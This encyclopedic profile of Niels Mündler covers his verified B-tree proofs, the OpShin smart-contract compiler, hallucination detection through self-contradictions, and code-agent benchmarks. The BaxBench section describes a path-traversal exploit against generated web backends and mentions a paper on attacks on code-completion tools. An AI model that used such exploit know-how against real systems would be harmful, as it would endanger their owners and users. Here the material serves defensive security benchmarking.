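# Niels Mündler: education, career and research on reliable language models

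## Education, early work and the move to ETH Zurich

Niels Mündler is a German computer scientist who works on the reliability and security of AI systems that write text and code. Since July 2024 he has been a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, in the Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab (SRI Lab), where Martin Vechev advises him. He published his earlier papers as Niels Mündler. By July 2026, when *Generative Compilation* appeared (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026), he was publishing as Niels Mündler-Sasahara, still with an ETH Zurich affiliation.

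Mündler studies large language models (LLMs), which are trained on large amounts of text and generate text or code in small units called tokens, each a word or a piece of one. A hallucination is false or unsupported content that an LLM presents as fact. A code agent is an LLM that uses tools to read, edit and run code over many steps. Researchers compare such systems on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Formal verification is much more demanding. It requires a mathematical proof, usually checked by a program, that software meets a precise specification. The proof covers every input the specification allows, not only the cases a benchmark's makers thought of.

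Mündler lists second place in the 2016 German national informatics contest on his SRI Lab page. He studied for a bachelor's degree in computer science at TU Munich from October 2017 to March 2021, with an exchange semester at the National University of Singapore from August 2019 to January 2020. He then studied for a master's degree at ETH Zurich from October 2021 to December 2023. He also helped run a start-up between 2021 and 2023, which overlapped almost completely with his master's degree. He joined the SRI Lab as a research associate in January 2024 and started his doctorate six months later.

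### Proving a B-tree correct

Mündler submitted his bachelor's thesis, *A Verified Imperative Implementation of B-Trees* (Mündler, 2021), on 9 February 2021. In it, he proved that a working implementation of the B-tree, a classic data structure, was correct. Tobias Nipkow, whose lectures had introduced Mündler to computer-assisted proof, supervised the thesis, and Peter Lammich advised him on the logic he needed to reason about memory.

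A B-tree is a search tree for data on slow storage such as a disk. Fetching a block from disk takes far longer than searching inside it, so the tree packs many keys into each node, which keeps it very flat. Every path from the root to a leaf has the same length. The keys in each node are sorted, and the subtree to the left of a key holds only smaller keys, while the subtree to the right holds only larger ones. In a tree of order *k*, each inner node has between *k* + 1 and 2*k* + 1 subtrees, except the root, which may have as few as two.

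By this definition, a tree with *h* levels holds at least 2(*k* + 1)^(*h* − 1) − 1 keys. If *k* is 1,000, which is modest for a real database, a tree needs about two billion keys before it can have a fourth level, so a lookup in any smaller tree reads at most three nodes. However, every update has to preserve the tree's shape, and programmers easily make mistakes in the code that does this. If an insertion leaves a node with more than 2*k* keys, the program must split the node, pass the median key up to the parent, and perhaps split the parent too, all the way to the root.

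Mündler defined correctness using an ordinary mathematical set as the specification. In this specification, elements(*t*) is the set of keys in a tree *t*. Insertion is correct if, for every valid tree *t* and every key *x*, insert(*x*, *t*) is a valid tree and elements(insert(*x*, *t*)) = elements(*t*) ∪ {*x*}. A membership test is correct if it returns "true" exactly when *x* belongs to elements(*t*). The specification involves no nodes, splits or memory addresses, so a reader can check it by eye.

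Mündler went from there to efficient code in two steps. He first wrote a functional program, which treats the tree as a mathematical object containing lists and returns a new tree instead of changing the old one. Such programs suit proof by induction. He carried out the proofs in Isabelle/HOL, an interactive theorem prover in which the user lays out the argument and its intermediate goals, and the software fills in routine steps and checks the whole proof.

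The functional program runs inefficiently, so the second program is imperative, meaning that it changes memory in place, with arrays instead of lists and pointers instead of subtrees. Mündler proved it correct by showing that it refines the functional one. Suppose *R*(*t*, *p*) means that the memory reachable from pointer *p* represents the tree *t*. He had to show that if *R* holds before both programs carry out an operation, it also holds between their results. The functional program's guarantees about sets then hold for the imperative program too.

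Pointers make the proof harder because a write to one part of memory might change another part that was assumed to stay the same. Separation logic, which Lammich had taught him, deals with this. Its characteristic formula, *P* ∗ *Q*, is true when *P* and *Q* hold of two regions of memory that don't overlap, so a proof about one subtree doesn't have to cover its siblings. A search could also run forever if the pointers formed a loop, so the guarantee applies only to memory that represents a proper tree.

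The following year, Mündler and Nipkow (2022) extended the method to B+-trees, the variant behind virtually all modern relational databases, in *A Verified Implementation of B+-trees in Isabelle/HOL*. A B+-tree stores all its data in the leaves and uses the keys in the inner nodes only to direct the search. Each leaf usually has a pointer to the next, which makes range queries efficient. To find all bookings between two dates, a database descends the tree once and then follows the pointers from leaf to leaf.

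The links between leaves make the proof harder, though, because each leaf can now be reached from both its parent and its left neighbour, and the functional tree cannot express that sharing. Mündler and Nipkow left the links out of the functional version and reasoned about them only at the level of memory. The proof for range queries therefore has to combine two views of the same data, as a tree on the way down and as a list along the bottom.

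Two earlier teams had produced machine-checked proofs of B+-trees. Neither had verified a true range query, and both searched each node key by key, which is impractical when a node fills several kilobytes. Mündler and Nipkow specified only what a search within a node must return, and based the rest of the proof on that specification. They could then add a binary search, which halves the remaining keys at each step, without changing anything else. The evidence on speed is less direct, because the thesis infers the running time from a proof that the height of the tree grows logarithmically with the number of nodes.

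Mündler's page lists a best paper award for the B+-tree work at "ICTAC 2021", but the year looks like a mistake. Mündler and Nipkow's paper is in the proceedings of ICTAC 2022, a colloquium on theoretical computing held in Tbilisi from 27 to 29 September 2022, and Nipkow's web page also gives 2022 for the paper. Neither source mentions the award, so Mündler's page is the only evidence for it.

### OpenSwap and OpShin

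Mündler was already working in a second field when the B+-tree paper came out. From 2021 to 2023 he was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenSwap Technologies AG, a start-up specialising in smart contracts. These are programs that control when funds may move and are stored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together.

The company's main visible product was MuesliSwap, an exchange on the Cardano blockchain where people trade tokens without handing them to an intermediary. *Sharing liquidity between DEXs*, a funding proposal to Cardano's community grant programme, Project Catalyst, describes the applicants, OpenSwap Technologies, as "the team behind MuesliSwap". The biography in another Catalyst proposal, *Plutus V3 for OpShin*, lists Mündler as a co-founder of the exchange.

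In a white paper of 25 October 2021, MuesliSwap (2021) proposed to revive the traditional order book for Cardano. Exchanges on Ethereum, the best-known smart-contract blockchain, rely on a shared global state that every trade updates. Cardano has no such state; it records separate parcels of funds, which transactions consume and replace with new ones. On MuesliSwap, a user writes an order directly onto the blockchain, independent "matchmakers" look for matching orders, and the smart contract governs the resulting trade. Unrelated pairs of orders involve different parcels, so many trades can run in parallel. In *Interview with MuesliSwap*, the team of eight told Cardanians that the exchange had opened in November 2021, and both the team and Cardanians called it the first on Cardano. The team answered as a group, so it is hard to tell which parts of the design were Mündler's.

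The company was in liquidation in June 2026, according to Swiss register data in OnlineInfo.ch's *OpenSwap Technologies AG in Liquidation* (2026). Mündler is not listed among its officers there, and he says his role ended in 2023.

OpShin, which he started under the name Eopsin, has lasted longer and is closer to his later research. Cardano runs contracts in a low-level language called Plutus Core, and developers at first had to write them in Haskell. Few people know Haskell. Project Catalyst's *OpShin Core* puts its share of active GitHub users at 0.39%, against 14.75% for Python. Mündler responded with a compiler that lets people write the contracts in Python.

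OpShin accepts a strict subset of Python. Its developers want every program that compiles to be valid Python and to give the same output on an ordinary computer as on the blockchain. Matching output lets a programmer test a contract with everyday tools before any money depends on it. OpShin also adds a type system, a set of rules about which kinds of value a program may use where. Python has optional type annotations, which it ignores by default when a program runs. OpShin enforces them, then erases the types from the compiled contract because Cardano limits a contract's size and the number of steps it may take. Valid Python and matching output are design goals that OpShin's developers back with tests, which give weaker assurance than the B-tree proofs.

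Mündler continued the project into his doctorate. He managed a grant from October 2023 to March 2024 that funded nine new features, according to OpShin's *Project Catalyst Closeout Report*. He then managed a second grant, from March to August 2024, for a bug-bounty programme that was to stay open after the grant ended until developers had claimed all the bounties. In the closeout report for the bounties, OpShin recorded a 100% increase in participating developers. A further grant, with milestones from February to August 2025, was for adapting the compiler to a new version of Plutus. Its proposal describes Mündler as founder, CTO and CEO, "running the whole thing as a one-man show", though with help from a regular contributor, Julius Frost.

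### The SRI Lab and his research aims

The lab he joined had already worked on both of these interests. Vechev, who leads it, came to ETH Zurich from IBM's research centre in New York and works on both artificial intelligence and programming languages. He also founded INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. On his SRI Lab page he describes three companies he co-founded. DeepCode built a system that learned to find errors and security flaws in programs, and the security firm Snyk bought it in 2020. ChainSecurity, which the accounting firm PwC bought the same year, offered mathematical guarantees for smart contracts and similar systems. LatticeFlow works on the robustness of AI models.

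Nearly all of Mündler's papers on language models are joint work, and he has worked with some co-authors repeatedly. Jingxuan He has co-written most of them and by July 2026 was at the University of California, Berkeley. Mark Niklas Müller was a doctoral student at the SRI Lab from January 2021 to April 2024 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher, focusing on provable guarantees for machine-learning models. He is now chief technology officer of LogicStar AI, an ETH spin-off that develops code agents for fixing bugs. He and Mündler co-wrote SWT-Bench, a 2024 benchmark of how well code agents write tests, and a 2026 study of AGENTS.md files, which give such agents standing instructions.

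Veselin Raychev co-wrote the AGENTS.md study, whose first author is Thibaud Gloaguen. Raychev also worked on BaxBench, a benchmark that tests whether generated server programs are secure and correct. Mark Vero is the first author of that paper. Slobodan Jenko shared first authorship with Mündler on a 2025 paper about attacks on code-completion tools. Jasper Dekoninck, listed in SRI Lab's *thesis topics* as a former master's student, went on to a doctorate at the lab. He worked with Mündler and Vechev on controlling the output of diffusion language models, which fill in text in a flexible order.

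Mündler says he wants to make LLMs more reliable and secure, with an emphasis on "the faithfulness and correctness of generated text and code". He looks for thesis students with a strong background in programming languages and formal methods, and suggests projects that apply formal methods to LLMs. An older profile, which ecosyste.ms' *nielstron* reproduces, gives his academic focus as software testing, verification and data management; the tagline above it now reads "Working on Code LLM security". His subject has changed, but he still uses many of the same methods. For *Generative Compilation*, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues again wrote machine-checked proofs, this time in the Lean prover, about a method for giving compiler feedback to a model while it is still writing code.

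The older methods transfer only in part, however. The B-tree proofs worked because a set is a complete and very short description of what the tree should do. No comparable description exists for a paragraph about a historical figure. Code falls in between, because the programming language has precise rules but what the user wanted from the program usually isn't written down in full. Mündler's first paper on language models was about text, the harder of the two. The csauthors bibliography *Niels Mündler* lists it at ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, shortly before his doctorate began. It concerns self-contradictions, which are pairs of sentences from the same model that cannot both be true. A reader can recognise such a pair as an error without knowing which sentence is false.

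## Detecting and removing self-contradictions in generated text

Mündler, He and colleagues (2024) looked for false statements in generated text without consulting outside sources. They prompted a model twice for the same information and checked whether both answers could be true. Mündler was a master's student when he posted the paper, *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, in May 2023 with Jingxuan He, Slobodan Jenko and Martin Vechev.

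An LLM picks each token by sampling from a probability distribution, so it can continue the text it has written so far, the context *c*, with a sentence *x* on one run and a different sentence *x′* on the next. If the two sentences are logically inconsistent, they form a self-contradiction. At least one of them must then be false, and both may be. For example, if a model gives someone's birth year as 1955 and then as 1957, the right answer could be 1956.

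### Trigger, detect, revise

The finished text contains only *x*, so the method must first generate a second sentence, *x′*. Mündler and colleagues use a small extraction program to break *x* into triples of subject, relation and object. They then withhold the object and prompt the model for a sentence that supplies it. Running the model again from *c* is less reliable because the new sentence may be about something else, and if asked to paraphrase *x*, the model will copy the facts it has been shown.

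The team's conference slides, *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of LLMs* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2024), give an example from a short biography of the Canadian historian Thomas Chapais. ChatGPT had written that he was born in Saint-Denis-sur-Richelieu, Quebec. When given only the biography's opening sentence and the incomplete triple ("He"; "was born in"; _), it answered Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie.

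In the second step, an analyzer model, which may be the same LLM, receives the context and both sentences. Following its prompt, it reasons about whether the two sentences contradict each other and then concludes with yes or no. The analyzer can do this without knowing anything about Chapais, because a person can't have two birthplaces.

If the analyzer finds a contradiction, the method prompts it again to remove the conflicting information and keep the rest. In the paper's example, two sentences about the computer-vision researcher William T. Freeman give different birth dates but the same birthplace, so the revised sentence drops the date and keeps the place. The method then puts the revised sentence into the text and checks the text again, because each change alters the context for later sentences.

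Every step except extracting triples uses an ordinary prompt. The method therefore works on "black-box" models, whose users can send text and read replies but can't see the model's internal probabilities.

### The 2023 results

The experiments tested GPT-4, ChatGPT, Llama-2-70B-Chat and Vicuna-13B. The main task was to write encyclopedic descriptions, and a second set of experiments used shorter question answering. Mündler and colleagues found self-contradictions in 17.7% of the sentences ChatGPT produced. The rate of error can differ a good deal from this rate of contradiction, and OpenAI has long since replaced the ChatGPT model they tested.

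Their detector reached an F1 score of about 80% with ChatGPT as the analyzer. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision *P* and recall *R*, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either is low. Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are contradictory, and recall is the share of contradictory pairs that the detector flags. A precision of 90% and a recall of 72%, for example, give an F1 of 80%. If 17.7% of pairs were contradictory, a detector that flagged every pair would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 30%.

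The revision step removed up to 89.5% of the contradictions, depending on the model. Deleting the whole text would remove all of them, so this number means little without knowing what content remains. Mündler and colleagues say that their revisions preserve fluency and informativeness, but the Chapais biography in the slides shrinks from about 210 words to about 105 and loses every date. One sentence that had credited Chapais with helping to set up the National Battlefields Commission now describes the commission without mentioning him.

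Some of those deletions removed errors, such as a judgeship that Chapais never held. But the second sentence correctly gave his birthplace as Saint-Denis-de-la-Bouteillerie, and the method removed both that and the wrong birthplace, leaving "born in Quebec". The revised biography still describes his *Cours d'histoire du Canada* as a two-volume work, although it has eight volumes.

The team released the method as a public tool, ChatProtect, which shows ChatGPT's replies with the self-contradictory passages removed. Sometimes it replaces the whole reply with a notice that the model can't answer reliably, as it does for a question about the "4th square root of 123". The code is on GitHub. The website offers prepared examples and a live chat, but no recent source confirms that the live chat still works.

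### Retrieval and SelfCheckGPT

The usual alternative in 2023 was retrieval, which finds relevant documents and checks the generated sentence against them. This works only if the fact is written down where a search can find it. Mündler and colleagues could not verify 35.2% of ChatGPT's self-contradictions using online text. In those cases, a retrieval system would have had no text to check against, but the contradiction itself revealed an error. Retrieval works better when a model is consistently wrong about a well-documented fact, so the team presented the two approaches as complementary.

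The method most similar to theirs, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023), had come out two months earlier. It also relied on the idea that invented facts change from one sample to the next. It drew 20 further responses to the same question and scored each sentence of the original by how well the 20 agreed with it. Its five variants measured agreement in different ways, from simple word statistics to asking an LLM whether a sample supports the sentence. Manakul, Liusie and Gales tested these on 238 biographical passages written by GPT-3, in which human annotators had judged 73% of the sentences at least partly inaccurate.

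SelfCheckGPT lets the model write freely and relies on the samples happening to cover the same facts. Its prompting variant needs 200 separate checks for a ten-sentence passage. ChatProtect steers the model to one fact at a time, so it gets a usable comparison from a single extra sentence. Mündler and colleagues compared their detector with only three of the five SelfCheckGPT variants. They left out the prompting variant and the one built on a classifier trained to recognise contradictions, which are the two most like their own detector. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how much of any advantage comes from the triples and how much from using a capable LLM as the judge.

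### Falsehoods that a model repeats

Checking for self-contradictions can reveal only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose a model gives the true answer to a question with probability 0.7 and one fixed false answer with probability 0.3. Two independent answers disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so a perfect contradiction detector would flag 42% of pairs. If the model gave the false answer every time, the detector would find nothing because the answers would never disagree.

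With the first model, the sentence already in the text is the true one in half of the flagged pairs, or 21% of all pairs. In another 9% of pairs, both answers are false, so the error goes unnoticed. If the probabilities were swapped, so that the model was wrong 70% of the time, its answers would still disagree in 42% of pairs. Disagreement therefore shows that a model is unreliable on a question, but not whether it is usually right.

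One of ChatProtect's own examples is a short article about a football match between Manchester United and Chelsea in April 2019. The tool cut two passages but kept the claim that United won 1–0, when the match finished 1–1. The error illustrates an objection to the 2023 method in *A statistical measure of trust in generative AI* (2026), which argues that many factual hallucinations produce no internal contradiction.

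Mündler and colleagues also acknowledge that their method compares only sentences sampled at the same position in the text. If the second paragraph of a biography has its subject retiring in 1933 and the sixth has them starting a first job in 1940, the method doesn't compare the two sentences. A reader might spot that contradiction more easily than the hidden ones ChatProtect looks for.

How much the first limit matters depends on how many errors repeat, which researchers have since measured. The later studies described here tested related methods rather than ChatProtect itself. These methods compare whole answers, mostly to short factual or exam questions, so the numbers apply only roughly to ChatProtect.

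Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted an error as self-consistent if 15 random samples all meant the same as the model's default answer. As Qwen and Llama models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Larger models therefore made fewer mistakes overall, but a growing share of them were ones that resampling can't reveal.

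Tan and colleagues also tested semantic entropy, a detector that measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied across samples and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores are expected because the self-consistent errors are defined by their consistency. More surprisingly, detectors trained on the models' internal activity also did worse on these errors, though they stayed well above chance.

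The share of repeated errors differs a lot between models. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) sampled three answers per question from four small open models. Asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, one model answered baseball all three times; he is a footballer. Depending on the model and question set, errors with a dominant repeated answer made up 16% to 77% of hallucinations. The same question often produced a repeated error in one model and scattered errors in another, so a developer can't assume that a rate measured on one system holds for another.

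The best evidence on newer commercial models comes from finance. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, both since superseded, on professional exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They varied each question, for example by rewording it, translating it or reordering the options. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) were highly consistent across the variations, and in 77.7% of those the model gave the identical wrong answer every time.

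Their data also show why people still use consistency as a filter. About 34% of the inconsistent answers were wrong, against 6% of the consistent ones. Discarding the inconsistent answers would remove about a tenth of all answers and cut the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%. But most of the errors are among the consistent answers, so consistency does not guarantee that an answer is correct.

The filter does worse on harder questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that a frontier model was wrong on 48% of the questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, on which its samples largely agreed. Results for agents are more encouraging. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents running on Gemini 3 Pro were right on 86.5% of the tasks they approached consistently and 41.2% of the others. For GPT-5 the figures were 85.9% and 53.1%. Part of the difference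 arises because agents tend to be both consistent and correct on easy tasks. After adjusting for difficulty, the link between consistency and correctness remained substantial for Gemini, was weak for GPT-5 and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was consistent and correct on so many tasks that it left little variation to study.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, go further and conclude that detectors measure consistency, not correctness. They tested 16 older open models on multiple-choice questions. Their conclusion is too strong for their adaptation of SelfCheckGPT, whose scores also differed between right and wrong answers on two of the three main benchmarks. But their medical example shows why the distinction matters. One version of Llama 3, asked about a pregnant patient with suspected Lyme disease, changed its answer when the options were reordered,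 which might at least make a doctor suspicious. Another version chose tetracycline every time, a drug with known risks in pregnancy.

The obvious remedy is to use information from outside the model. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey, describes a successor method, SAC3, that rephrases the question and also puts it to a second model. Tan and colleagues found evidence that using a second model helps. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had a self-consistent error, and adding signals from a second model improved their detector. Zhang and colleagues are less hopeful. They found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 shared 159 highly consistent errors on a common set of 4,264 items, where independent mistakes would have produced about 45 shared errors of any kind. The two studies used different models and questions, so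 they don't strictly conflict, but a second model is a weaker check if it tends to fail on the same questions.

Retrieval can correct a repeated falsehood if the right document exists and the system finds it. Ganesh and colleagues found that retrieval reduced errors overall, but that rewording a question could make the system fetch a different document and change its answer. Some errors that had been stable therefore became variable, which gives a consistency check a chance of catching them.

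## Measuring what code agents can do

Since 2024 Mündler has worked on three benchmarks that run tests to measure functional correctness, which means whether a program does what the task asks. He led the first, on writing tests. Mark Vero led the second, on security, and Thibaud Gloaguen led the third, on the standing instructions that developers give to code agents.

### SWT-Bench: turning a bug report into a test

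In *SWT-Bench*, Mündler, Müller and colleagues (2024) gave code agents bug reports and asked them to write tests that reproduce the bugs. Developers need such tests to confirm that a bug exists and that a fix has removed it, but many dislike writing them. The team presented the paper, first titled *Code Agents are State of the Art Software Testers*, at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference.

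Suppose a shop's software has a function, parse_price, that turns text into a number. A customer reports that "1,200.50" comes out as 1, because the function stops reading at the comma. The agent sees the report and the code but not the developers' patch, the code changes that fixed the bug. A good test checks that parse_price("1,200.50") returns 1200.5, so it fails on the old code and passes on the patched code. A test of "5.00" passes on both, so it doesn't detect the bug. A test that checks for 1200, leaving out the 50 cents, fails on both because the test itself is wrong.

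A test reproduces the bug if it fails on the original code and passes on the patched code. An agent solves a task if at least one of its tests reproduces the bug and none of them fails on the patched code. Without the second condition, an agent could submit many guesses and succeed if just one was right.

The tasks come from SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents write a patch and hidden tests check it. Its creators started from about 90,000 pull requests, or proposed changes, to 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294. Mündler and colleagues dropped 311 of these because the real patch didn't run or didn't reliably pass its own tests, leaving 1,983 tasks in projects that average more than 1,500 files. To save money, they ran their experiments on a subset of 276 tasks called SWT-Bench Lite.

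SWE-agent, an existing bug-fixing agent running on GPT-4, performed best. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with little changed except its instructions, and 18.5% when the instructions also told it to run its tests before submitting them. LIBRO, a method designed for reproducing bugs, solved 14.1%. GPT-4 solved only 3.6% when given a single plain request, partly because fewer than half of its answers were patches that a computer could apply. It solved 9.4% when the team let it use a more forgiving patch format, so formatting errors explained part of the low score.

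A pass or fail result doesn't show how close a failed attempt came, so the team also measured change coverage, the percentage of lines changed by the real patch that the new tests run. This counts both the old lines that the patch removes and the new ones it adds, but not comments and other lines that never run. If a patch replaces two lines with three, and the tests run both old lines and two of the new ones, change coverage is 4/5, or 80%. The best version of SWE-agent averaged 69.4% on the tasks it solved and 18.0% on the rest, while the developers' own tests averaged 72.0%. Coverage shows only that a test ran the code, and the test may still have checked for the wrong result.

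Generated tests can also help identify correct fixes. The team had SWE-agent write both a fix and a set of tests for each bug, then kept only the fixes that passed all of their tests. Precision, the share of kept fixes that were correct, more than doubled to 47.8%. Recall was 20%, meaning the filter discarded four in five correct fixes. This makes it useful when a developer has to review every fix by hand, but a poor choice when the aim is to fix as many bugs as possible.

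An agent that could fix a bug was no more likely to reproduce it with a test. SWE-agent wrote a successful test for 44 of the 276 bugs and a successful fix for 50, but did both for only seven. If the two abilities were unrelated, about eight bugs would fall into both groups.

LogicStar and ETH Zurich set up a public leaderboard for SWT-Bench, and by March 2026 its top entry, a system using Mistral AI's Devstral 2, had a success rate of 89.1%. This isn't directly comparable with the 2024 score of 18.5%, because the leaderboard combines results on Lite with results on another subset, Verified, and some systems write stand-alone scripts that don't have to fit into a project's existing tests. Most of the bugs are also old and public, so newer models may have seen the fixes in training. Mündler and colleagues checked for this problem in GPT-4 by comparing bugs from before and after its training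 cutoff, but had too few recent bugs to reach a conclusion.

### BaxBench: code that works but isn't safe

A program can pass every functional test and still let an attacker in, so *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests the same code for both correctness and security. Models have to write web backends, the server programs that handle requests from a website or app. The benchmark has 392 tasks, covering 28 scenarios in each of 14 software frameworks.

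For each task, the model receives a description of the backend and a precise list of the requests it must handle. The benchmark runs the generated program in an isolated environment, sends it ordinary requests to see if it works, and then attacks it. For example, a backend that returns files from a user's folder by name may not check the names, and so accept one like "../../secret.txt", which points outside the folder. An exploit can plant a random string in a file outside the folder, request that file and see whether the string comes back. The tests and exploits interact with the program only through its requests, files, database and resource use, so the same ones work for all 14 frameworks.

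If the string comes back, the code has a security hole. If it doesn't, another attack may still succeed, so the security score is an upper limit. Unlike the B-tree proofs, testing leaves this kind of gap.

*BaxBench* originally reported top scores of 60% for working code and 35% for code that was both working and secure. Claude Sonnet 4.5, since superseded, later reached 81% and 60%, according to *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026). That paper left out exploits that try to exhaust a server's memory or processing power, because many of them penalized programs for things the task had never specified. Leaving out exploits can only raise a security score, so part of the improvement may come from this change.

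Tobias von Arx led AutoBaxBuilder, a follow-up to BaxBench, with Mündler, Vero, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev. Security experts had written every BaxBench scenario by hand, at about three hours each, but new scenarios are needed because models keep improving and may be trained on the existing ones. AutoBaxBuilder uses an LLM, GPT-5 in the main experiments, to invent a new backend and write tests and exploits for it, which are tried out on sample solutions written by several other models.

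An LLM may write an exploit that doesn't work, or one that reports a vulnerability where there is none. The pipeline therefore tests each exploit on two versions of a program and keeps it only if it breaks the vulnerable version and fails against the safe one. To create the pair, the pipeline starts from a sample solution and has the LLM write a second version with the vulnerability repaired or, if the original was safe, added. The LLM doesn't see the exploit's code while it does this. A new scenario takes about two hours of computing and costs less than $4, and a person needs another 15 minutes to check it.

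Von Arx and colleagues generated new tests and exploits for the 28 original BaxBench scenarios. They audited all 71 exploits by hand and found one that was unsound. The generated functional tests agreed with the expert-written ones on 80.9% of solutions. Some of the disagreements arose because two BaxBench tests were wrong and two task descriptions were ambiguous. The generated exploits flagged more than twice as many insecure programs as the original ones, often because they covered more kinds of attack, so the original security scores were probably too high. But the generated exploits also missed 164 insecure programs that BaxBench had caught, mostly because they didn't check for passwords stored as plain text.

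The team then built 40 new scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was again the best of the models they tested. It wrote working code for 83% of the tasks, but its code was both working and secure for only 36%, so an exploit succeeded against more than half of its working programs. On the ten hardest scenarios, which require about five kinds of request instead of one or three, the share of programs that were both working and secure fell to 25%, while the share that worked stayed at 83%.

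Newer agents show a similar gap between working and secure code. In the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* from Endor Labs, a security vendor, the agent Cursor with GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 84.9% of tasks in April 2026 and secure code for 24%. The benchmark's tasks and scoring differ from BaxBench's, so comparing the two sets of results can't show whether models are improving.

Mündler also approached security from the attacker's side in the code-completion paper with Slobodan Jenko, which his SRI Lab page lists under ICML 2025.

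### AGENTS.md: do standing instructions help?

Many developers now write a context file for the agents that work on their project. The file, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describes how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow. More than 60,000 public projects had one by early 2026. Companies that make agents recommend these files, and most agents have a command that generates one.

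In *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested whether context files help agents complete real tasks. They used 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, but none of its projects had a context file written by developers, so they collected 138 more tasks from 12 less well-known Python projects that did, including OpShin, Mündler's smart-contract compiler. Many of these projects had bug reports with little detail and few tests, so an LLM agent wrote the task descriptions and tests from the real patches. The researchers then checked them and loosened the tests for 25 tasks because those tests required details the descriptions hadn't mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message.

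They ran four pairings of agent and model: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2 and with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with Qwen3-30B-Coder. They tested each pairing without a context file and with one it had generated. On the 138 new tasks, they also tested each with the developers' own file. Success rates on those tasks were as follows.

| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file |
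|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% |

Generated files lowered the four models' average success rate by 2 percentage points on these tasks (*p* = 0.37) and by 0.5 points on SWE-bench Lite (*p* = 0.87). The developers' files raised it by 2.4 points (*p* = 0.21).

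If the developers' files made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap of 2.4 points or more about one time in five. This probability is the *p*-value, and it is too high to count as detecting an effect. A 95% confidence interval, calculated from the *p*-value with a normal approximation, runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6. The experiment is therefore too small to rule out a gain of 6 points, which would be a useful improvement from a short text file.

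The effect on cost is much clearer. Generated files raised it by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks, and developers' files raised it by about 19%, all statistically significant increases. Agents with a context file ran more tests and read and searched more of the project. They also followed the file's instructions, so the lack of a clear benefit wasn't due to agents ignoring them. For example, agents used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task on average when the file mentioned it, and almost never otherwise.

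Gloaguen and colleagues think generated files mostly repeat what the project's documentation already contains. When they deleted the documentation, generated files raised success by 2.7 points on average. They also removed one section at a time from the generated files and retested GPT-5.2. Leaving out the section on testing cut the cost by 21% on the new tasks and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. They advise skipping generated files for now and keeping handwritten ones to the minimum an agent needs.

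#### Two versions and the replies

The abstract of the 13 February 2026 version made a stronger claim, that context files "tend to *reduce* task success rates", although the introduction reported an average gain of 4% from the developers' files. The revised version says only that context files do not generally improve success, which fits the *p*-values better. An abstract on the ICLR 2026 conference site makes an intermediate claim of "no improvement". The study found that context files increase costs but found no reliable effect on success in either direction. Much of the press coverage reports the first version, so readers may mistakenly think the study showed that context files do harm.

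Other researchers had already reported that AGENTS.md files made a coding agent more efficient. In *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files on the Efficiency of AI Coding Agents*, Lulla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran Codex on 124 small changes from ten projects, with and without the developers' file. With the file, the median run took 28.64% less time and produced 16.58% fewer output tokens. They did not evaluate whether the code was correct, though they looked over 50 of the tasks to make sure the agent had made a serious attempt.

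This is hard to reconcile with the higher costs that Gloaguen and colleagues found. The discrepancy may arise partly because cost also depends on the tokens an agent reads, which far outnumber those it writes. In Lulla and colleagues' data, the median total number of tokens was slightly higher with the file. The mean was about 10% lower, but not statistically significantly so. Their tasks were also limited to 100 changed lines, and they chose projects whose files described the code's structure and conventions. *The Role of Agentic Instruction Categories for Code Generation* (2026) objects that such research treats AGENTS.md as a single thing, when different types of instruction may have different effects.

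In July 2026, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, on up to 17 tasks from three projects, again including OpShin. Claude solved 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 solved 58.8% without and 56.9% with. Khatri found no benefit for correctness, but calculated that the study would have needed 120 to 200 tasks to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point effect. It therefore can't rule out the modest gain that the larger study left open.

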